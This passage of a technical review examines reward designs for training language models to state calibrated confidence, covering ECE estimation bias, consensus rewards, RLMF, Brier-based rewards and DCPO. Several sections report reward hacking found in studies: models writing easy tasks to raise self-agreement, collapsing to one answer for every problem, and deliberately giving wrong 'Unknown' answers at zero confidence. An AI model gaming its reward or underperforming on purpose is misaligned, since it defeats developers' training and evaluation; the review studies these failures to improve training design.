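A calibration score can also level off because the test can't detect smaller errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, spread evenly over ten confidence groups. With 100 answers in each group, chance makes the accuracy differ from the stated confidence by about three percentage points on average. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and the model's measured ECE will be about 0.03. RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03 on a test of that size, so the trained model may have had no calibration error left to remove.

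Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) by simulating perfectly calibrated models with confidence scores patterned on those of an image classifier. With 200 examples and 15 groups, the standard method gave substantial calibration errors even though the true error was zero. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it distorts the curve most near the end of successful training. Estimates were less biased when groups had equal numbers of answers than when they covered equal ranges of confidence. Other estimators reduce the bias further, for example by estimating the error due to chance in each group and subtracting it.

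ECE also depends on the number of groups. Ghosh and colleagues measured the ECE of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. On the same 842 questions, it was 0.050 with 15 groups and 0.034 with ten. A change of that size between two checkpoints would look like real progress.

The three parts of the Brier score also depend on the grouping, and they add up to the score exactly only if all answers in a group have the same confidence. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) avoids the need to choose groups. It fits the graded answers with a curve that never falls as confidence rises, though according to the paper this fit can look too good on small samples. The Brier score itself needs no groups, so comparing it with a(1 − a) is a simpler way to check whether confidence is informative.

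Wrong grades are harder to correct because they change the highest reward a model can reach. If 5% of the grades in the example with two halves were reversed at random, the chance of an answer being marked right would fall from 90% to 86% on the easier half and rise from 30% to 32% on the harder half. The highest possible reward would drop from 0.45 to 0.42, and better self-knowledge could not make up the difference.

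Real grading errors are often one-sided. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five mistakes. In all five, the grader had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. Errors like these make accurate confidence look too high. HotpotQA has a similar problem because Damani and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches the answer key exactly. One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, but the key has "Lithuanian-born French", so the answer counts as wrong. A reward based on such grades trains the model to predict both whether its answer is correct and whether its wording will match the key.

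In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found pervasive label errors in popular tests and revised examples from fifteen of them. Such errors matter more as models improve. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly and 2% of the answer keys are wrong, about two thirds of its apparent mistakes are right answers marked wrong. High confidence in those answers would be justified, but it would lower the model's measured AUROC.

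## Rewards built from the model's own agreement

The maximum reward from graded answers depends on how often the model is right, but a model can earn the maximum consensus reward while misjudging every task.

### From eight verdicts to a reward

In KnowRL, the model proposes a task and then judges eight times whether it could do it. If F of the eight verdicts are "feasible", the reward is the share on the majority side:

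r = max(F, 8 − F) / 8

| Verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|
| 4 feasible, 4 infeasible | 0.50 |
| 6 on one side, 2 on the other | 0.75 |
| 8 on one side | 1.00 |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task. If a model always fails at a puzzle but calls it feasible eight times out of eight, it gets a reward of 1.00. If it split its verdicts evenly, its reward would fall to 0.50, although its judgment would be closer to the truth. Six correct verdicts and two wrong ones would also get a lower reward than eight wrong ones.

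The formula also ignores the model's original label for the task. A model can propose a task as feasible, call it infeasible eight times, and still earn 1.00. That would be an error in Kale and Dhami's first test, which checks whether a later judgment matches the original label. The reward could therefore be at its maximum while scores on that test stayed in the forties, where both models finished.

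As the verdicts converge, the model has less to learn from. If each verdict has a 75% chance of being "feasible", all eight verdicts agree on about 10% of tasks. At 99%, they agree on 92%. Training depends on differences in reward within a comparison group, which might contain 16 tasks, KnowRL's batch size. If four tasks split the verdicts evenly, eight split them 6 to 2 and four are unanimous, the rewards are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average is 0.75, so the advantages run from −0.25 to +0.25. If all 16 tasks are unanimous, every advantage is zero. That would happen in about 28% of batches if each verdict had a 99% chance of being "feasible", and in 88% at 99.9%.

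Many algorithms divide the advantages by their spread, which keeps the updates large for longer but makes them noisier. If 15 tasks are unanimous and one has two dissenting verdicts, that task's advantage is −0.23 before the division and −3.9 after it. In the more varied batch, a task with an even split gets only −1.4, so two dissenting verdicts late in training can change the model more than an even split did earlier.

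This kind of saturation could explain why KnowRL's progress levelled off, but Kale and Dhami don't report how close the model was to total agreement with itself by then.

### The reward is attached to the task

Kale and Dhami say the update uses pairs of a task and its reward. If so, training makes the model more likely to write tasks that earned high agreement. They expect training to make its judgments more stable too, but those pairs don't include the eight verdicts, so the verdicts would change only because proposing and judging use the same weights.

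The average reward can then rise because the tasks get easier to classify. Suppose obvious tasks earn 1.00 and borderline tasks earn 0.70 on average. If a model proposes equal numbers of each, it averages 0.85. If it shifts to nine obvious tasks in ten, it averages 0.97, even if it judges each task the same way as before. Scores on the first test could rise for the same reason, because the model also writes those tasks. The SelfAware questions are fixed, so easier tasks cannot explain the gains there.

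Kale and Dhami saw signs of this drift in spot checks during training. The models proposed tasks that were too simple or too complex, using keywords and phrasing that raised agreement. Kale and Dhami call this reward hacking and try to prevent it with filters for near-duplicates, giveaway words and garbled text.

None of these filters measures how easy a task is to classify. One of Llama's feasible tasks from iteration 25 is to translate "The cat sat on the mat" into French. It is fluent and has no forbidden keyword, so it passes as long as it differs from earlier tasks. *SeRL* (2025), the training framework that KnowRL adapts, discards tasks on which the sampled responses are all correct or all incorrect. A similar filter in KnowRL could drop tasks with unanimous verdicts.

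Another problem is that Kale and Dhami's hyperparameter tables list a temperature of 0.0 for the eight verdicts with both models. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so its eight verdicts on a task would be nearly identical. Almost every task would then earn 1.00 from the first iteration, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from.

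The reported temperature of 0.0 may be a misprint, because it is hard to reconcile with gains of nine percentage points or with the paper's description of eight independent judgments. But Kale and Dhami also report a temperature of 0 for the three repeated attempts at each initial task, where repetition would be equally uninformative, so they may have overlooked the effect of this setting. If the 0.0 is correct, something other than differences in consensus must have produced most of the improvement.

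### Sharpening

Most research on agreement as a reward concerns answers to questions, not judgments of feasibility. The model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

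Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this concentration of probability on outputs the model already favours. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) credit Huang, Block and colleagues with proposing sharpening as the key to self-improvement and build on the idea in their own method.

An example shows why sharpening helps at first and then stops helping. On 80% of a set of questions, a model gives the right answer in 60% of its attempts. On the other 20%, it gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%. Its overall accuracy is 54%. If training sharpens its answers completely, the model always gets the first group right and the second group wrong, so its accuracy rises to 80%.

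The starting model could have reached the same 80% by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer. *SeRL* explicitly aims for a single response after training to do as well as a majority vote did before. If learning on one question doesn't improve answers to others, accuracy cannot rise further, so a plateau is the expected result of successful training.

Sharpening also removes information about which answers are right. In the example, agreement on the most common answer starts at 60% in the first group and 50% in the second, so higher agreement is a sign that the answer is right. After training, agreement is 100% in both groups, so its AUROC is 0.50, even though accuracy has risen by 26 points.

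### Self-training that rises and then collapses

In practice, continuing to train on majority votes after this plateau can make the model worse. Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems without using the answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and earned a reward for agreeing with the majority. They tested it on problems outside the training data, taken from three competitions.

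The self-trained model's peak accuracy was about twice that of the starting model on all three training sets. On two of them, it matched the peak of a model trained with correct answers. On the third and hardest, the 17,398 problems of the DAPO collection, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving slowly. The self-trained model's best performance there was about 75% of the other model's final performance.

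The reward jumped to its highest level just as accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The reward rose because giving one answer to everything guarantees perfect agreement. Training on the easier MATH problems also led to a collapse, but only after more than two passes through the data.

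A much smaller training set produced a plateau instead. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of a single competition, accuracy and reward both levelled off quickly and accuracy stayed high. For nearly every problem, the model had settled on an answer that it gave each time. They suspect that it then stopped receiving a useful training signal, while a larger dataset keeps supplying new problems that push the model towards giving the same answer to all of them.

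KnowRL also generates new tasks at every iteration, so it resembles the large dataset in this respect. But a KnowRL run covers at most about 3,600 tasks, whereas the peak on DAPO came after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Because the models, tasks and learning rates differ, these numbers cannot be used to predict when KnowRL would collapse, but they show that a rising curve over a few thousand tasks is weak evidence of stability.

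Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage. The first was to stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers; 1% of DAPO was enough. The second was to train on fixed majority answers from the original model, which made training more stable with similar performance. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented reward hacking even after three passes. This method needs no answer key, because selecting problems by how strongly the model's own votes agreed worked as well as selecting them by its pass rate.

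Similar collapses occurred in other experiments. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote training quickly reached the highest reward and then collapsed on two datasets. In one example, the model reasoned correctly but wrote "0" as its final answer, apparently because that answer won agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting on several combinations of model and subject, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics stayed stable. When the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on science questions, its reward rose suddenly and then its performance got worse.

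Rewarding certainty directly can fail even sooner. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems and rewarded them for more concentrated token probabilities. Accuracy generally rose for fewer than 20 steps, then declined, sometimes to below the starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, with little improvement in reasoning. As training continued, the models also used words such as "but" and "wait" less often, which often mark a change of direction in reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

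Zhang and colleagues found little benefit for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. They attribute this to low entropy, meaning that these models already concentrate their probability on a few alternatives, which leaves little to sharpen. KnowRL started from two such models and still reported gains. However, it rewarded agreement on feasibility, and Zhang and colleagues did not test majority voting, so their result is a reason for caution about KnowRL but does not directly contradict it.

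*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more positive, arguing that training with majority-vote rewards tracks training with verifiable answers. It also says that it is unsettled when training without labels works, and that gains can come from spurious rewards or from test material in the training data. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the votes supplied useful information.

### Self-judgment as a multiplier

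Internal signals look more promising when combined with an outside check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use a model's judgment of its own performance to adjust how strongly training reinforces each reply, a method they call RLMF.

Its main target is faithful calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its replies. The model states its confidence after every sentence, and a second model checks whether other sampled replies to the same question support that sentence. If 15 of 20 replies support it and the other five contradict it, the model's intrinsic confidence is 75%, so it should have stated 75%.

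For each reply, the calculation has four parts:

1. The faithfulness reward, f, is 12 times the average of 1 − (c − g)² over the sentences, where c is stated and g is intrinsic confidence.
2. The actual performance, F_gold, is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of intrinsic confidence.
3. The predicted performance, F_pred, is the model's answer, from 0 to 1, when asked how confident it is that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence.
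4. The accuracy of that self-judgment is Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)².

With o for the sum of the other rewards and bars for averages over the group of replies, the advantage is

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄)(1 + Z) if f is above average

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise

Suppose a reply's faithfulness reward is 1.0 above average, its other rewards are average, and its actual performance is 0.8. If the model predicts 0.8, Z is 1 and the advantage is 2.0. If it predicts 0.3, Z is 0.75 and the advantage is 1.75. Even an error this large in self-judgment reduces the advantage by only an eighth. The formula therefore slightly favours accurate self-judgments and gives nearly double weight to the faithfulness of above-average replies.

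Liu and colleagues trained on questions from one trivia dataset and tested on ten datasets. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and confidence unrelated to the model's consistency scores about 0.5.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF without selected training data | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The standard version and the full method both used training questions selected partly using the model's own ratings of how well its wording matched its confidence. All three trained versions began with a supervised stage, which alone raised Llama's score to 0.72.

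The paper claims that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure matches the results on Qwen3-8B, where standard training scored 0.51 and RLMF scored 0.83. But standard training had left Qwen3-8B with a lower score than the untrained model, which partly explains the size of the gap. On Llama, where standard training worked, the gain was 9%.

Liu and colleagues' ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, show that the gain depends on details. On Llama, replacing the squared error in Z with an absolute error lowered the score to 0.77, no better than standard training. Replacing the 1 in (1 + Z) with 0, 2 or 4 gave scores of 0.69, 0.76 and 0.71. Those changes mostly alter how much weight above-average replies receive, so the weighting matters. A control with Z fixed at 1 would show how much the self-judgments add.

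Liu and colleagues also tried using Z as a separate reward. Without a faithfulness reward, the score was 0.71. They point out that a model could cheat by stating poor confidences and predicting that it had done badly, which would earn it the full self-judgment reward. Counting Z only for sufficiently faithful replies raised the score to as much as 0.83, but accuracy in that version was only 22%, compared with 41% for RLMF.

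Liu and colleagues report that the models' self-judgments kept improving during RLMF training, and argue that their method avoids the decline that Zhang and colleagues found. But RLMF also rewards correct answers, which another model grades against an answer key. In an early experiment without the self-judgment multiplier, removing this reward lowered Llama's accuracy on trivia from 39% to 27%. The results therefore don't show that a model could avoid collapse using internal feedback alone.

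### Faithful confidence can still be wrong

A model that gives the same birthplace for an author in every sampled reply is perfectly faithful if it states 100% confidence, even if the birthplace is wrong. Sharpening makes faithfulness easier to achieve, since a model that always repeats its answer can earn the full faithfulness reward by always claiming certainty. In RLMF, the rewards based on graded answers discourage that strategy when the repeated answer is wrong.

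Compared with standard reinforcement learning, RLMF raised Llama's faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84, meaning that its statements matched its consistency better. But its consistency became a poorer guide to whether it was right, with the Brier score of its intrinsic confidence worsening from 0.20 to 0.26. On Qwen3-8B, that Brier score improved from 0.26 to 0.19.

Faithful calibration can still be useful when consistency is informative. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers had twice the resolution of stated confidence. A faithful model could give users that information in a single reply. But even perfectly faithful confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the consistency it reproduces.

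## Why rewards from graded answers lose force

Graded answers provide an outside check, which consensus rewards lack. But as a model's confidence approaches its true chance of being right, the remaining error has a smaller effect on the reward, and training may stall before the error is gone.

### Small errors and noisy outcomes

Under the Brier reward, stating a confidence that is off by d lowers the expected reward by d². If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.09 per answer, stating 70% lowers it by 0.01, and stating 62% lowers it by only 0.0004.

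Steady learning can therefore look like a plateau. If the error halves at regular intervals, from 32 points to 16, 8 and 4, the first halving raises the average reward by 0.077 and the third by only 0.005.

Small errors are also hard to detect, because each outcome depends partly on luck. For an answer with chance p of being right, stating p + d instead of p changes the Brier penalty by

(p + d − y)² − (p − y)² = d² + 2d(p − y)

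where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average change is d², but its standard deviation over single outcomes is 2d√(p(1 − p)). After n outcomes, the standard error equals the expected loss of d² when

n = 4p(1 − p) / d²

When a model has a 60% chance of being correct and is rewarded by Brier score, the average reward lost to a ten-point error in its stated confidence equals one standard error after 96 outcomes. A five-point error takes 384 outcomes and a two-point error takes 2,400. Reaching two standard errors takes four times as many.

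Evidence of a calibration error must come from graded answers on which the model makes that error. If the model is ten points too confident on every question, 96 replies are enough to detect it. If the error affects only one question in a hundred, collecting the same evidence takes 9,600 replies. This helps explain why training often corrects average confidence early but improves discrimination slowly, since discrimination depends on errors that differ between questions.

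The formula also assumes that the trainer scores both confidences against the same outcome, but GRPO compares different replies, some right and some wrong. With the RLCR reward, a right answer at 70% confidence scores 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. That gap of 1.40 easily hides a difference of 0.01 between the average rewards at 60% and 70% confidence. The standard error of that comparison falls to 0.01 only after about 8,200 replies at each confidence. RLCR's run on reading questions had 640,000 replies, but far fewer for any particular type of question. Progress can therefore slow before the optimum even if the model has all the information it needs.

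### Confidence values that the model never tries

Sampling more replies doesn't help if they all state the same confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but always states 90% confidence. Its average reward is 0.27. Stating 60% would raise the average to 0.36, but none of its replies do, so training can't reinforce that answer.

Replies that state an unusual confidence level improve training only slowly because they are rare. If one reply in 1,000 states 60%, a group of 32 replies will include such a reply about 3% of the time. Even then, it can mislead training, because a right answer at 60% earns a reward of 0.84, less than the 0.99 for a right answer at 90%.

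The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. When *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B for correctness alone, the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which cuts the standard deviation from roughly eight percentage points to three. Damani and colleagues found that almost all of their correctness-trained model's confidences fell between 90% and 100%. They suggest that such a model may be a poor starting point for confidence training because its outputs vary less. This could explain why later training with a Brier reward left its AUROC at 0.53. RLCR training started from the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and produced a model that used the full range of confidences.

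Even the RLCR model usually stated similar confidence levels when Damani and colleagues had it analyse the same answer 16 times. Its confidence varied more between complete attempts at a question, but the answers could also differ, so the effect of confidence on the reward was mixed with the effect of whether the answer happened to be right.

A reward for abstaining can limit exploration in another way. Damani and colleagues trained a model that earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for admitting that it didn't know and 0 for a wrong answer. On HotpotQA it reached an AUROC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.69 and 0.03 for RLCR. They point out that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them and so lose the chance to improve on them. The reward also trains the model to judge only whether its confidence is above or below 50%.

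### RLCR's mathematics runs

During training, a model can also fail to explore different ways of reasoning before it states its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model's calibration improved, but its written analyses of uncertainty stayed generic and rarely mentioned particular steps in the solution.

They therefore added a supervised warm-up. The base model solved 500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, wrote an analysis of the uncertainty in each solution. Qwen learned to reproduce these examples before reinforcement learning began. The examples contained no confidence scores.

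The first four columns of results average three mathematics tests. The last averages five tests of factual knowledge, science, common sense and reading.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy on other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 72.9 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 52.5 |
| Correctness reward with a separate classifier | 72.9 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 52.5 |
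| RLCR | 72.7 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50.9 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 43.8 |

A constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.20 at these accuracies. RLCR alone improves on that by 0.03, and adding the warm-up doubles the improvement to 0.06. Both runs used the same reward and training problems, so RLCR alone had not reached the best Brier score possible with that reward.

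The classifier supports this conclusion. It started from the same base model and learned to predict which of the correctness-trained model's replies were right. Its AUROC of 0.78 shows that a model of this size could extract much more information from such replies than RLCR's stated confidence contained. The classifier learned directly from the grades, without trying different confidences and comparing their rewards.

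However, the warm-up doesn't cleanly test whether exploration had failed, because DeepSeek-R1's analyses may have taught Qwen new ways to check a solution as well as giving it a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

The loss of accuracy on other subjects was mostly a formatting problem. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. When Damani and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling it not to do this, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 49.8%. Part of the gain in discrimination also disappeared, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.75 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.62 on the other subjects.

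### Guessing and deliberate errors

Some rewards favour the wrong behaviour from the start. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) that scoring only correctness encourages guessing. If a correct answer scores 1, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0.

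"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a scoring rule with a stated threshold t. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

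A confidence score can discourage guessing, but a badly chosen one invites deliberate errors, the confidence reward hacking described earlier. Tan and colleagues write f(c) for the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that a scheme gives no incentive for deliberate errors, and makes honest confidence at least as good as any other, exactly when it meets three conditions:

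1. The slopes satisfy f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c. Call this shared ratio h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If h(c) is always negative, honest confidence is the single best choice. A correctness reward meets all three conditions with h(c) = 0, so it encourages neither deliberate errors nor calibration.

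The third condition matters because an honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). By the second condition, this gap never shrinks as confidence grows. If it starts at zero or above, a better answer never has a lower expected reward than a worse one.

The third condition also explains why doubling the Brier penalty can reward deliberate errors over honest attempts. If the penalty has a weight of k, the gap at zero confidence is 1 − k, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-2, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns 2p² − p on average. A deliberate error given with zero confidence earns 0, which is more than the honest attempt earns when p is between 0 and one half.

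Tan and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA-Modified, in which they removed two of each question's sources at random. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training. Brier-1 is the RLCR reward, and Log-1 adds a logarithmic score to the correctness reward.

| Reward | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier-1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
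| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Compared with the correctness reward, Brier-2 lowered accuracy by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, in relative terms. This fits the theory, since hard questions are more likely to fall below the threshold. Log-1 has a higher threshold, about 65%, and lowered accuracy more. Some models trained with unsafe rewards answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

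The threshold does not reliably predict the outcome of a given run. On the hardest problems in BigMath, a mathematics dataset, most attempts failed, yet accuracy was almost the same with Brier-2 (31.9%) as with the correctness reward (32.3%). On DeepMath-103K, another mathematics dataset, Brier-2 drove accuracy to nearly zero even on easy problems, where the correctness reward reached 53%. A model may not learn to cheat even when the reward gives it an incentive to, and a model that does learn may also cheat on questions it could have answered.

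The calibration curve can level off at a perfect score even though the model gives only wrong answers, as in Damani and colleagues' toy task. Tan and colleagues warn that selective cheating may escape notice if overall accuracy rises during training.

### Uneven penalties

Rewards with the same optimum can penalise errors in stated confidence differently. The Brier penalty is symmetric, so if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% or 40% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. One of Tan and colleagues' alternatives gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Under this reward, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. An imperfectly trained model therefore loses less by being somewhat underconfident than by being equally overconfident.

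Tan and colleagues arranged eight such rewards on a spectrum, from penalising underconfidence more heavily to penalising overconfidence more heavily, with the correctness reward at the end that favours overconfidence. In most of their experiments with three models, confidence shifted along the spectrum as expected. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath-103K, where many replies had an invalid format. A model may therefore level off slightly overconfident because its reward penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence.

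Stronger penalties for overconfidence slowed gains in accuracy in the runs described earlier, and the loss can be large. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen 2.5 3B reached 33% accuracy with the reward in the example above, compared with 53% with the correctness reward. The example reward meets all three conditions, so deliberate errors would not have improved the model's expected reward.

Changing the shape of the penalty does not make small errors easier to detect. For a small error d, the first condition gives an expected loss of about |h|d²/2 and a standard deviation of |h|d√(p(1 − p)) per outcome. The factor h cancels in their ratio, so detecting the error takes about 4p(1 − p)/d² outcomes under every smooth proper scoring rule, the same number as under the Brier score.

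### When the algorithm distorts the reward

The training algorithm can make a model poorly calibrated even when the reward is sound. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards, as many versions of GRPO do, can make a model severely overconfident.

One study examined models that predict the probability of an uncertain event, so every prediction in a group is scored against the same outcome. Suppose the event has a 60% chance of happening, and half the predictions in a group say 70% and half say 80%. Under the Brier reward, the 80% predictions earn 0.05 more than the 70% predictions if the event happens and 0.15 less if it doesn't. The average difference is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.15 = −0.03, so training should favour 70%.

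Dividing by the spread makes the gap between the two predictions the same size whether or not the event occurs. The 80% predictions get an advantage of +1 if it occurs and −1 if it doesn't, which averages +0.2, so training now favours the worse prediction. As long as the event is more likely than not, the same process keeps pushing confidence towards 100%.

Bereket and Leskovec used a logarithmic reward. They first tested a tiny artificial model on 20 categories of event, each with its own probability. Standard GRPO drove its predictions to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from real experiments.

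| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Removing the division fixed the problem. Accuracy barely changed, because it depended only on whether the prediction was above or below 50%.

The effect on question answering is less certain, because some replies to a question can be right and others wrong. But if a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly, all eight replies in a group will be right 43% of the time. Their rewards then differ only because of confidence, and the most confident reply always gets the highest reward. Dividing by the small spread in rewards strengthens the push toward higher confidence. The flat curves in Damani and colleagues' and Tan and colleagues' runs must have other causes, because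 neither team divided by the spread.

### Averaging over thresholds

Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning applies Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule during training. Wu and colleagues first tried random thresholds, but these hardly affected the model's refusals. The model refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where refusing has no benefit.

They attribute the failure to noise. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The average penalty over all thresholds from 0% to 100% is infinite, so a few wrong answers at very high thresholds can dominate an update.

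Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives the same reward as RLCR. This removes the incentive to guess and the noise from random thresholds, but small errors and confidence levels the model hasn't tried remain a problem. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the random-threshold run used GRPO, while this one used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward.

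The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 29.1 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Stated, after correctness training | 36.1 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Stated, after training with the averaged reward | 39.5 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Critic's prediction, after correctness training | 38.7 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

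The averaged reward produced a Brier score well below the 0.24 of a constant forecast, so the model had learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The critic did about as well. It learns by directly reducing its squared error against the reward, so it doesn't have to find good confidence values by chance.

The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Although training had used only mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which means the model had become better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. But it was still far too confident overall. It answered 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.34, whereas stating 5.8% confidence for every answer would have given a score of 0.05.

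Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that their version of behavioural calibration, which combined confidences from several points in the reasoning, did worse than RLCR. On six mathematics tests, it gave Qwen2.5-7B an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while RLCR reached 0.58. On Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76. The starting model affected AUROC more than the choice between these two methods did.

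Lee and Lee's method has the model give separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. It penalises the gap between them when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. It raised AUROC to 0.60 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B. However, these penalties make the confidence in the answer that maximises expected reward lower than the true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance, it is 58.6% if both penalties have a weight of 0.1, and 48% if both have a weight of 1. Some of the method's improvement in calibration may therefore come from offsetting the models' usual overconfidence. That would not explain the higher AUROC on Qwen3-8B, since lowering every confidence by a similar amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

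### Separating confidence from the answer

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* addresses how learning to answer and learning to state confidence can interfere with each other. If a model is overconfident and its more confident replies are more often right, reinforcing right replies also raises its average confidence. Calibration requires lowering that average, so training for the two goals changes the weights in opposite directions.

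The method, called DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence that follows. This also reduces noise. If confidence gets only a Brier reward, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer at 70% confidence falls from 1.40 to 0.40. Comparing the average rewards for 60% and 70% confidence then takes about 480 replies at each level, down from 8,200.

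DCPO reduces the noise further by scoring confidence against both the individual grade and the share of right replies in the group. When every confidence is scored against the same share, luck in the individual answers no longer affects the comparison. With groups of eight, a squared penalty and a true chance of 60%, 12 groups (96 outcomes) are enough to detect a ten-point error, the same number of outcomes as in the original formula. The group share alone would give right and wrong replies to the same question the same target, so the individual grade is needed to tell them apart.

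Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward uses the absolute difference and is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Using the share of correct answers in a group as the target limits the distortion. If the chance of success is 60%, the confidence that earns the highest expected reward is 62.5% with groups of eight, compared with 100% when the target is a single outcome.

On five mathematics tests, DCPO reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO and was 4.3% higher than with RLCR. In Damani and colleagues' study, RLCR's combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on both reading and mathematics. In Lee and Lee's study, it lowered accuracy by two points on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 on Qwen3-8B, but by more than seven on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The conflict therefore varies between runs and is negligible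 in some. In the theory, it also disappears once the model is no longer overconfident, so it can slow progress but does not by itself impose a permanent limit.

Damani and colleagues suggest the opposite, that learning accuracy and calibration together may help both. Their evidence is that training confidence separately gave a weak result. But that training began after correctness training had finished, when the model nearly always stated high confidence. DCPO trains both abilities at the same time and separates only their rewards, so the two results are compatible.

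### Scoring every confidence value

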